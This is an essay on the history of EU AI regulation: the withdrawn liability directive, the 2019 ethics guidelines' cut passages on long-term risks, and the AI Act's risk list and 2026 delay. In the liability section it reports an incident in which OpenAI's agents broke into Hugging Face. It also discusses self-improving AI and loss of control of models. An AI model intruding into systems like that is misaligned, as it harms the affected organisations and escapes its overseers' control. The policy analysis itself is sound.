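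Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 on 20 May 2025 to reject the AI liability directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. There was a case for waiting, since the new product liability directive did not yet apply and most of the AI Act's duties had not taken effect. Some in industry also thought withdrawing the AI liability directive could simplify a patchwork of AI rules.

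Supporters replied that without the directive, businesses would face a patchwork of national laws. The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* argued that companies needed legal certainty as much as victims did, and that opaque systems made it hard to say who was responsible. Voss, who now firmly defended the directive, accused the Commission of "a Wild West approach" that helped only big technology companies, according to the law firm Wiggin. He and Brando Benifei, a Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission to revive an updated version.

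The Commission confirmed the withdrawal of its AI liability proposal at the end of July 2025, despite resistance from some MEPs and governments (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). On 24 July, Parliament had published a study that found both directives insufficient and called for strict liability for high-risk AI systems (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*). On 3 December, the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

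By late October 2026, the Commission had not proposed a successor. In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens asked for one, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centre-right Swede Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Benifei objected that the AI Act's fines punish companies without compensating their victims.

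Voss's view of the risks also seems to have changed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that Voss had criticised companies for doing too little to avoid losing control of their models.

### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation of 2019 | EU law in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Producers are liable for defective software and updates | Binding, in the new product liability directive |
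| Easier proof against producers | Binding, through disclosure and presumptions |
| No development risk defence | The defence remains as a general rule |
| Easier proof of fault against operators | Partly in the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew |
| Strict liability for operators of risky machines in public | No Commission proposal; national law decides |
| Operators are liable for autonomous systems as for human helpers | No Commission proposal; national law decides |
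| Logs, with a presumption against whoever lacks them | No such presumption; the AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems |
| Compulsory insurance for serious risks | No new general duty |
| Compensation for lost data | Binding for data not used professionally |
| No legal personality | No law creates it |

Most of the recommendations that survived concern the manufacturer, while most of those dropped concern whoever deploys the machine in public. Opponents of the AI Liability Directive called it premature, but there is no record of them claiming that the danger was unrealistic.

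Without a presumption about missing logs, even claims against manufacturers can be weaker. Under the new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that kept no logs has none to disclose. The experts would have counted the absence of logs against the company.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in one of the incidents behind that year's debate. The company could not claim compensation under the new directive, because only individuals can. The directive also exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The strict liability that the experts proposed would probably not have applied either, since they designed it mainly for heavy, moving machines.

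The experts also recommended that a company using an autonomous system in place of a human helper be liable for it just as it would be for the human. National laws on such liability differ, and in Germany an employer can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. The experts did not settle how to judge a machine's conduct. They leaned towards comparing it with a human's until machines became better at avoiding harm, and after that with that of other machines on the market.

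## Long-term risks and red lines in the ethics guidelines of 2019

The Commission asked the AI HLEG to write ethics guidelines for anyone who builds or uses AI, and then to recommend policies and investments to the EU and its governments. The group released a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. Its members disagreed about whether to warn of machines that did not yet exist and whether to list uses of AI that Europe should ban.

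### Fifty-two members and a rule of consensus

Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the fullest account of its procedure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission chose members from 28 countries, and 44 per cent of them were women. It wanted philosophers, lawyers and engineers as well as consumer groups, trade unions and companies, because the guidelines would depend on companies applying them voluntarily.

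Critics thought companies had too many seats in the group. In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who represented Europe's universities in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers (Metzinger 2019). Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, based on interviews with several members, counted lobbying associations together with companies and arrived at 26, exactly half. In *Laying down the law on AI*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now, which had a member in the group, complained of a business majority, but neither count supports that. The group was still unbalanced. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection.

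One member, Jaan Tallinn, was well known for worrying about human extinction. He was an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, and he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price. The Commission's list gave his affiliation as an investment company, so a count by employer would class him as an industry member. Neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta describe what he argued.

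Under its rules of procedure, the group was to adopt its documents by consensus and vote only if consensus failed. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha regards this as proof that no camp could impose its views on the others. But a consensus rule makes it easier to block text than to include it. Any member determined to remove a sentence could hold up the whole document, and the group had little time to wait, with nine months and nine meetings for the guidelines and a second report to prepare as well.

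### What the draft said about longer-term concerns

The first chapter of the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ended with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". According to a notice at the top, members had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns. The fifth item had its own notice, which described it as "highly controversial".

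The group began that item by observing that all current AI was limited to particular domains and needed skilled people to set its targets. It then named three longer-term possibilities and explained each in a footnote.

- **Artificial consciousness.** If machines could have experiences, they might suffer in large numbers, and people might have to grant them rights. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had declared that they were trying to build such machines.
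- **Artificial moral agents.** These would reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which might make it hard to keep responsibility with human beings.
- **Self-improving general AI.** A system with general abilities might design a more powerful successor without supervision, which might design another. Even if the original designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived the process.

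The group conceded that such concerns were "by their very nature speculative" and that the three examples seemed to belong to the very distant future. But it argued that a low probability was not enough reason to dismiss these dangers, because the harm could be very high. It concluded that people should keep them in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. Price later made a similar but much stronger argument about improbable disasters, whereas the group asked only for research and gave no threshold for acceptable risk.

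The passage also withstands Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics better than one might expect. A laboratory with a declared aim exists now, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Smuha notes that a number of laboratories inside and outside Europe were also trying to develop general AI. The group offered no comparable evidence for moral agents, and it said that existing systems could not do what the definition of a moral agent required.

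### How the passage shrank

The final guidelines kept the heading "Potential longer-term concerns", with one short paragraph under it. The group kept the remark that AI was still confined to particular domains, and the advice to bear in mind "unknown unknowns" and "black swans", events so rare that nobody can compute their probability. It dropped the three footnotes and their reasoning. It also replaced the call for research funding with a call for "regular assessments of these topics", without saying who should carry them out.

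The examples moved to a single footnote. It states that some consider that artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "Transformative AI" "can be examples of such long-term concerns (currently non-existing)", while "many others believe these to be unrealistic".

Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had disappeared, apart from this footnote. They overlooked the paragraph, but they were right about the substance. The draft gave an argument about self-improving AI that readers could check for mistakes, while the final text says only that people disagree and gives neither side's reasons. Its use of "some" and "many" also suggests relative numbers, although the group adopted the text by consensus and published no count.

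According to Smuha, members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed until the last hour of the last meeting before the guidelines were adopted about whether general AI and moral agents were such risks. This explains why the guidelines put the shared view in the paragraph and the disagreement in a footnote.

Academics, rather than industry, seem to have driven the cut. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha also writes that disagreements over general AI often did not follow stakeholder groups. The dispute was boundary work among scholars over what a serious ethics of AI should contain.

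Floridi had given his reasons in a 2016 essay for *Aeon*, before the group existed. He called true AI "utterly implausible" and worry about it an irresponsible distraction from real problems, which is again the argument about scarce attention. Metzinger also told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he thought that unlikely dangers of this size should stay on the list. A footnote about who finds which scenarios realistic does not capture that disagreement.

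In the closing stage, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, but none of it was included. He agreed with Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

One related safeguard survived because developers could apply it to a very capable system without first deciding whether general AI was realistic. In the draft, the group wrote that the more autonomy people give an AI system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The final guidelines kept the rule but based it on human oversight, and called for more testing and stricter governance when there is less oversight.

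### From "non-negotiable" to "critical concerns"

Metzinger's better-known complaint was about red lines. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, to work out what nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list, which according to Klöver and Fanta included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind practised in China, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

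Metzinger described how the text was changed in "Ethics washing made in Europe", an article he published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines came out. He wrote that the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" from the text altogether. According to Metzinger, three of the lines were deleted, others were weakened, and those that remained were called "critical concerns".

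This is one participant's account, but others support parts of it. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had been keen to play down the risks of AI, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger does not blame only industry. He also mentions the members who wanted a positive tone.

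The December draft already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the name had changed before the public consultation began.

The draft still contained one unconditional prohibition, in its chapter on fundamental rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." A few pages later, under the critical concerns, the group was much less strict, writing that scoring by public authorities endangered citizens' freedom "especially" when it was disproportionate or violated fundamental rights. The heading of that passage referred to scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights", which rules out almost nothing, because a practice that violates fundamental rights is already unlawful. The final guidelines dropped the prohibition and accepted scoring if it had a clear justification and was proportionate and fair. They also moved the whole list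 of concerns from the chapter on ethical purpose to a section of examples at the back.

Metzinger told Parliament that "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." This is a slight overstatement, since he allowed in the next line of the same slide that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off. In a new section on trade-offs between principles, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other goods. Where no acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is a kind of red line, but the group left developers to decide whether their own products had reached it, and a developer who has already paid for a product is badly placed to decide. A list of forbidden uses would have taken that decision away from developers.

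### What the consultation asked for

The group invited comments on the draft for six weeks. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha summarises the comments without saying how many people held each view.

| Request | What the group did |
|---|---|
| Include, or leave out, general AI and moral agents (opinions were irreconcilable) | Short paragraph and footnote |
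| A less negative tone, or a less optimistic one | No common view to follow |
| Help for cases where principles conflict | New section on trade-offs |
| Stop mixing up law and ethics | "Lawful" became a separate condition of trustworthy AI |
| Cover all AI used in Europe, not just AI "made in Europe" | Wider scope |
| Explain how anyone can "trust" a machine | New paragraph on the people and processes around it |

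The group could act where the comments agreed. On general AI, the comments were divided in the same way as the group's members, so they gave neither side a reason to change its position.

People understood "long-term" differently. In a passage headed "Long term risks", the European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* called it "highly alarming" that the experts could not agree on such basic and well-documented threats. The federation suspected that the economic and strategic value of AI lay behind the controversies. Its examples concerned discrimination rather than general AI or conscious machines: a Google program that labelled a photo of a young black couple as gorillas, job advertisements that offered women lower-paid work, and an Amazon same-day delivery service that left out mostly black neighbourhoods in several American cities.

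The federation's main proposal was a European observatory where users could report incidents, as operators do in aviation and nuclear power. It also questioned the draft's claim that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks "on the whole", for which the group had offered no convincing evidence. The observatory would have suited both sides of the dispute over long-term risks, because it would have recorded present harms as they happened and watched for remote dangers coming closer.

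### Ethics washing, and the reply that law has its own job

On his slides, Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, discourage or replace regulation. He demanded binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules. In excerpts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also calls the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only human beings can be trustworthy, and argues that robust AI would help a dishonest government be dishonest more effectively.

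He nevertheless thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, and said so to journalists and to Parliament. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, he still called the basic European idea exactly right. He argued that if nobody could trust the ethics of American and Chinese technology, Europe might be able to sell trustworthiness.

Smuha replied to the charge of ethics washing that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who disliked this were complaining to the wrong people. Smuha also argued that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was reviewing several of them, and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. Ethics and law were "both necessary, neither sufficient", since law can lag behind technology or be a poor fit for some questions. After the consultation, a small legal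 task force separated legal duties from ethical advice in the text. The group also restated in the final version that the guidelines did not replace regulation and were not meant to deter it.

Others in the group defended the guidelines, or at least their usefulness. Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, called them a clear benchmark for responsible AI development. Access Now thought that ethical principles based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would be easier to turn into law later, though it also wanted the Commission to set red lines. Outside the group, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the guidelines on the day of publication, and its president said that all companies developing or using AI in Europe should take them as their basis (Bitkom, 2019). Molavi (2019), replying to Smuha in the same law journal, questioned the group's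 diversity and argued that the next step had to be enforceable law with effective red lines.

Smuha is right that ethics and law serve different purposes, but this doesn't fully answer Metzinger. Non-binding guidelines can still say that a use should never be attempted, as medical ethics often does. The group could not forbid citizen scoring because its mandate was non-binding, but that doesn't explain why it could no longer write that governments should never do it.

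Metzinger's accusation could mean that ethics replaced law, or only that it delayed law. Ethics did not replace law, since the EU went on to adopt the AI Act, but there is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018, for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time, and had not resumed it when the guidelines were published. They thought the pause served Digitaleurope and its members well. That does not show that anyone planned it, and a nine-month deadline for two reports is enough to explain it.

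### The red lines that came back in June 2019

The group published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. Pachl had expected the drafting to be difficult because even the preliminary talks had become heated.

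The group brought back several of the lost prohibitions. It asked for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. It wrote that nobody should be subject to unjustified biometric tracking or identification, including face recognition and the reading of emotions, and it wanted AI systems to have to identify themselves as AI. It also supported a moratorium on offensive autonomous weapons. Smuha reports that it asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and to consider mandatory traceability, audits and checks before use for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

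The bans the group recommended in June had exceptions, notably for surveillance on grounds of national security, which had to be necessary and proportionate. They were still much firmer than the April guidelines, most likely because the two documents had different audiences. In April the group was telling companies how to behave, and the companies represented in it would have had to follow any absolute prohibition. In June it was advising governments about laws, which the Commission was free to ignore and lobbyists would have other chances to oppose. The bans also covered things that few European companies sold. Although the guidelines had replaced "red lines" with "critical concerns", these uses still appeared in later texts, and Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits social scoring.

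The longer-term concerns did not return in the same way. None of the protective measures that Smuha singles out from the recommendations deals with general AI, consciousness or moral agents. This was partly because the April text had kept less of these concerns. It still named scoring and face recognition and described their harm, so a drafter could turn them into a ban in one sentence, while a measure against "unknown unknowns" is much harder to draft.

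### Whether the missing passage made a difference

Later texts would probably have looked much the same even if the draft's passage had survived intact, because it asked for research money and attention rather than a rule. The group also left the passage out of its remaining work on the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group tested its checklist for developers until December 2019 and issued the final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. The group based the checklist on the guidelines' seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, which did not include the critical concerns.

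The Commission took less from the experts than they had hoped. On 19 February 2020 it published a White Paper on AI, a document setting out options for legislation. Two months later, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group and had not even sent them a copy. They praised the plan to test AI systems before sale and the mention of risks to mental safety. But they found that the paper did not mention autonomous weapons, although Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a ban, and that it covered most of the group's detailed proposals in passing or not at all. One of these proposals was to create 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for each major European university, similar to the teaching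 network Metzinger had proposed to Parliament the year before. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

The Commission passed over proposals that all 52 members had signed, so it seems unlikely that three more footnotes on a subject they disagreed about would have moved it. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh did not mention general AI among the White Paper's omissions either. Their sharpest objection was to its division of AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors. They argued that applications move between sectors, that levels of risk change over time, and that anything not marked as high-risk could enter Europe unchecked and cause harm later in an unexpected place. Their argument fits systems with many uses quite well, and it did not require a forecast of superhuman machines.

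The draft guidelines argued against ignoring any of these long-term risks, on the checkable premise that all current AI was confined to particular domains. That was true in 2018, but general-purpose models have since made it false. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, though people still direct the work. The final guidelines kept the premise and rightly called for regular assessments, but the expert group finished its work in July 2020 without naming anyone to make them. Parliament had likewise named nobody to revisit its horizon of 10 to 15 years.

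## The 2021 proposal for an AI Act

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed a two-part test for high-risk AI. The application had to belong to a sector where significant risks could be expected, such as health care, transport or energy, and its use there had to make such risks likely. A hospital's appointment software would meet only the first condition, because a scheduling error rarely does serious harm. The exceptions were recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces), which would count as high-risk in every sector.

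The exceptions were a sign of the weakness that Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had complained about, since software that unfairly rejects job applicants does the same harm in a bank as in a hospital. The Commission received 1,215 contributions on the White Paper in a consultation that ran until June 2020. When it proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it dropped the sector test and classified AI mainly by its intended use.

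The proposal regulated the uses on a list, so a danger that belonged to no listed use got no rule. This let the Commission leave dangers out without arguing about whether they were realistic. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the proposal, the Commission wrote that the law should step in only where a worry was already justified or where people could reasonably expect one to arise soon. Parliament had set a similar limit of 10 to 15 years in 2017, but the Commission gave no number.

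### What the Commission wanted to ban, regulate and leave alone

The Commission distinguished three levels of risk in the memorandum. On its website, in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), it counted four, because it separated limited from minimal risk. The highest level, unacceptable risk, consisted of four practices that Article 5 would ban:

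- using subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to harm them or others physically or psychologically
- exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, with the same likely result
- scoring people's trustworthiness, if a public authority does it and the score leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life
- identifying people in public places in real time for police purposes, for instance with live face recognition

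The third ban revived one of the AI HLEG's red lines. The fourth had wide exceptions. Police could still use live identification to search for particular victims, such as missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects of certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve each use in advance.

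An AI system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it had a use listed in Annex III. The annex covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. According to the Commission, the dangers of these systems had already materialised or probably would soon.

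At the next level, the proposal only required companies and users to tell people when they were talking to a machine, when a system was reading their emotions, and when a realistic image, recording or video was artificial. For all other AI, the Commission suggested voluntary codes of conduct.

### Intended purpose

Which level applied to a system depended largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

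The concept of "intended purpose" comes from EU product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. It works well for a stairlift, which has one use that its maker knows in advance. Inspectors can test the lift for that use, and the maker is not responsible if someone uses it to move furniture. But when software has many uses, a company can influence its own classification through what it writes in the manual.

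The Commission defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that might result from predictable human behaviour, and it required providers to examine the risks of such misuse. But this duty applied only to systems that were already high-risk. A system did not become high-risk merely because its provider knew that customers would probably use it for something dangerous.

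### A CV screener and a text generator

The proposal classifies a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants as high-risk, whether or not anyone has shown that the particular program is biased, because Annex III lists software for "screening or filtering applications". The program's provider must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make the program keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider then assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and registers the program in a public EU database. An employer who buys the program must follow the instructions and stop using it if they suspect a serious problem.

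Another company might offer a program that continues any text a user types, with no stated purpose beyond generating text. The program would do none of the four forbidden things, would not be a safety component and would have no use listed in Annex III. If the company offered it as a chatbot, the company would have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious. The deepfake rule covered images, sound and video, so it would not apply to the program's text. The company could follow the other rules voluntarily.

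A personnel manager then pastes 200 CVs into the text generator and asks for the ten best. The applicants face the same risk of unfair rejection as with the CV program, and perhaps a greater one, because nobody has tested the generator for this task. Its provider still has no duties under the high-risk rules, because it never intended the generator for recruitment. Article 28 transferred the provider's duties to a customer who changed the purpose of a high-risk system, but the text generator had not been high-risk before the change. A lawyer could argue that the employer had put its own recruitment system into service, though the point was unclear in the draft.

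The legal position would be clearer if a small software firm built a recruitment tool on top of the generator and sold it. The firm would be the provider and would have all of a provider's duties, including those concerning training data it had probably never seen. According to MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, the concept of intended purpose "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems.

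When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, outside developers had already been able to use OpenAI's general text generator GPT-3 for ten months. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff document that made the case for the law, even described AI as "an emerging general-purpose technology". But officials classified AI systems by specific purpose, so a system without one was subject to almost no duties, even though nobody had found it safe.

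### How a use could join the list

The Commission wanted the power to add uses to Annex III without a new law. It could do so on two conditions. The use had to fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk had to be at least as great as the risk of the uses already on the list. Article 7 set out what the Commission should consider in making that comparison:

- the intended purpose of the system
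- how widely people use it or are likely to use it
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern, as shown by reports or documented allegations submitted to national authorities
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether the people affected depend on the result and cannot realistically opt out
- whether they are in a weak position, for instance because of their age or lack of money
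- how easily the result can be reversed
- whether existing law already provides remedies or prevents the harm

The criterion of past harm favoured documented dangers, but the Commission only had to take it into account. It could in principle add to the list a use that had harmed nobody if the possible harm was severe and widespread. The limit to eight areas was much stricter. To cover a new danger outside them, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to Parliament and the Council, however good the evidence was. The same applied to any new ban.

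The proposal required the Commission to consider regularly whether Annex III needed updating and to review the whole law five years after it began to apply. Parliament in 2017 and the AI HLEG in 2019 had not named anyone to carry out later reviews.

### What counted as evidence

Officials named six problems in the impact assessment. Two were threats to people's safety and violations of their fundamental rights. The other four were authorities' lack of powers to enforce existing rules, legal uncertainty for business, public mistrust of AI, and national rules that could split the single market. The evidence included the consultation on the White Paper, other meetings with interested parties, requests from Parliament and governments, the work of international organisations, and published research. Much of this was opinion. In the consultation, 83 per cent of respondents rated the possibility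 that AI might endanger safety as an important or very important concern, but that is weak evidence of how often accidents happen.

The Commission also paid for an outside study and referred readers to it for a broader analysis of the effects on fundamental rights. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was written by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS and colleagues. Officials admitted that the risks to rights were hard to quantify. They relied instead on court rulings, individual cases and reports by campaign groups, and the quality of this evidence varied a good deal between risks.

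| Danger | Evidence cited in the impact assessment | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring software | Research on hiring platforms; algorithms that showed advertisements for well-paid jobs more often to men | High-risk |
| Unfair profiling of people on welfare | A Dutch court ruling against the fraud-detection system SyRI; suspected cases in Denmark, Poland and Austria | High-risk |
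| Live face recognition | Use at a station in Madrid; a British ruling against the South Wales police | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Machines that claim to detect lies | A research project at the Greek, Hungarian and Latvian borders; doubts about the science | High-risk when police or border authorities use them |
| Manipulation of children | An experiment in which children gave in to pressure from a group of robots; a UNICEF report on chatbots | Banned if likely to cause harm |
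| Subliminal manipulation | Two magazine articles and a White House request for information from 2016 | Banned if likely to cause harm |

The evidence on hiring, welfare and face recognition concerned things that had already happened, but the case for banning subliminal techniques was much weaker. One of the two articles, in *Wired*, was about how digital assistants "might" manipulate their owners. The experiment on children was partly reassuring, because adults resisted the robots' pressure. The Commission would have had trouble justifying this ban if it had applied its own standard strictly. It also did not separately assess general text generators, which people were already using.

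The final AI Act kept the ban on subliminal techniques, and its recitals mention machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as possible means. Yadav (2025), in *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, describes these dangers as still speculative and asks whether the ban unnecessarily hinders a young technology. The ban applies only where harm is likely, so it should not affect honest makers of brain implants. But it shows that a danger with little evidence behind it could enter the law if it resembled an accepted wrong, in this case deception.

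The impact assessment also included a limited version of a concern that Parliament had cut in 2017. As an example of negative side effects, officials described an industrial robot controlled by an AI system that maximises the work rate in a workshop. If its designers defined the task too narrowly, the robot might damage property or hurt people in situations they had not foreseen. People who fear losing control of very capable AI often start from the same mechanism, a machine pursuing a badly specified goal. Officials cited a standard textbook for the problem and treated it as a matter of product safety, so they did not have to discuss how much it might grow as machines became more capable.

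### The options and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Commission compared five ways of regulating AI:

- Option 1 was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
- Option 2 was a separate set of rules for each sector or problem, as the need arose.
- Option 3 was a single law with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and was the one the Commission chose.
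- Option 4 was a single law with mandatory requirements for all AI, whatever its risk.

Only option 4 would certainly have covered a text generator without a stated purpose. It would also have covered spam filters, and the Commission considered it too expensive for what it would achieve. None of the five options classified systems by capability.

Before the Commission publishes a major proposal, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks whether the impact assessment supports it. The board met on 16 December 2020 and rejected the first version of the AI Act's assessment. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the board's opinions. The board asked officials for "a firm justification" of how they had selected the four prohibited practices, and for reasons for the list of high-risk systems. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify a high risk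 when AI is complex, unpredictable and keeps changing, and how a list that could change at any time would give companies legal certainty. It raised further objections about costs for small firms and the unclear relation to the planned rules on liability.

Officials revised the text and resubmitted it in February 2021. In March the board approved it and praised the improvements, but still found the cost estimates poorly explained, including where they differed from the outside study. According to the tables attached to the opinion, a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 per application on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance. The tables list the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "Not quantifiable" and give no estimate for it.

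Even after the board's approval, the list was not based on measurement. Officials had estimated what the rules would cost, but they had only examples of the harm the rules would prevent and a judgement of how serious it was.

### Can anyone calculate a risk to a right?

The sociologist Isabel Kusche, who compared the Commission's draft with later versions of the AI Act, thinks many of these harms are wrongly described as risks. In older fields such as nuclear energy, experts first estimated how likely an accident was and how bad it would be, and politicians then decided whether to accept the risk. The two steps were never fully separate in practice, but people could try to keep them apart. Kusche argues that even trying is impossible with fundamental rights, because deciding what counts as harm to a right already involves weighing one value against another.

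Suppose the CV program ranks applicants lower if they have career gaps, which more women than men have. Whether this violates the right to equal treatment depends on the employer's reasons and on whether a fairer method would have worked as well. A court can decide this in a particular case, but an engineer cannot look up the probability of a violation beforehand, because a violation is a legal conclusion about the facts.

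Kusche does not consider any entry in Annex III implausible, but she finds no rule from which the entries could be derived. The Commission could add a use if its risk equalled that of the listed ones, but nobody had said how to compare, for example, a wrongly refused loan with a wrongly refused visa. She expects the bodies that write technical standards to do much of this weighing, although they have no experience with fundamental rights, and to rank some values above others without saying so. She also doubts that trust, one of the law's declared aims, means much to people who cannot refuse an AI system. For example, an employee whose company evaluates her with AI must live with the result whether or not she trusts the system.

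The Commission defended its list as proportionate. The EU's Charter protects the freedom to do business and the freedom of science, so lawmakers who restrict them need a reason that others can examine, such as a court ruling or a documented case of discrimination, rather than a general fear of AI. This is close to Nordmann's view that a claim about the future needs support in present conditions. A list also tells a company in advance whether the rules apply to it, which a general duty to respect people's rights would not. Lawmakers often act on what is "likely" without calculating anything, so the lack of a formula does not make a list arbitrary.

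The defence justifies most of what was on the list, and Kusche does not really dispute that, but it is less convincing about what was missing. If the list was partly a political choice, so were its omissions, but the language of risk made them look like findings. The experts had assessed uses, and general text generators had no declared use to assess. A reader of the 2021 proposal could easily assume that experts had assessed these systems and found the risk to be minimal.

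### The amendment of 2026

The final AI Act kept the structure of bans, high-risk uses and transparency duties. Its high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were late. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe the package as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

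The provider of the CV program will therefore have no high-risk duties until almost eight years after the White Paper, although the Commission had singled out recruitment from the start and had evidence of harm. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy, very few of them from industry. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term dangers than about human extinction, and the Commission had the same priorities. The group largely agreed that whether European AI rules stay useful will depend more on how well authorities apply and enforce them than on their scope or technical details. By that standard, the delay weakens the law more than a gap in Annex III would.

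In the same amendment, lawmakers banned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

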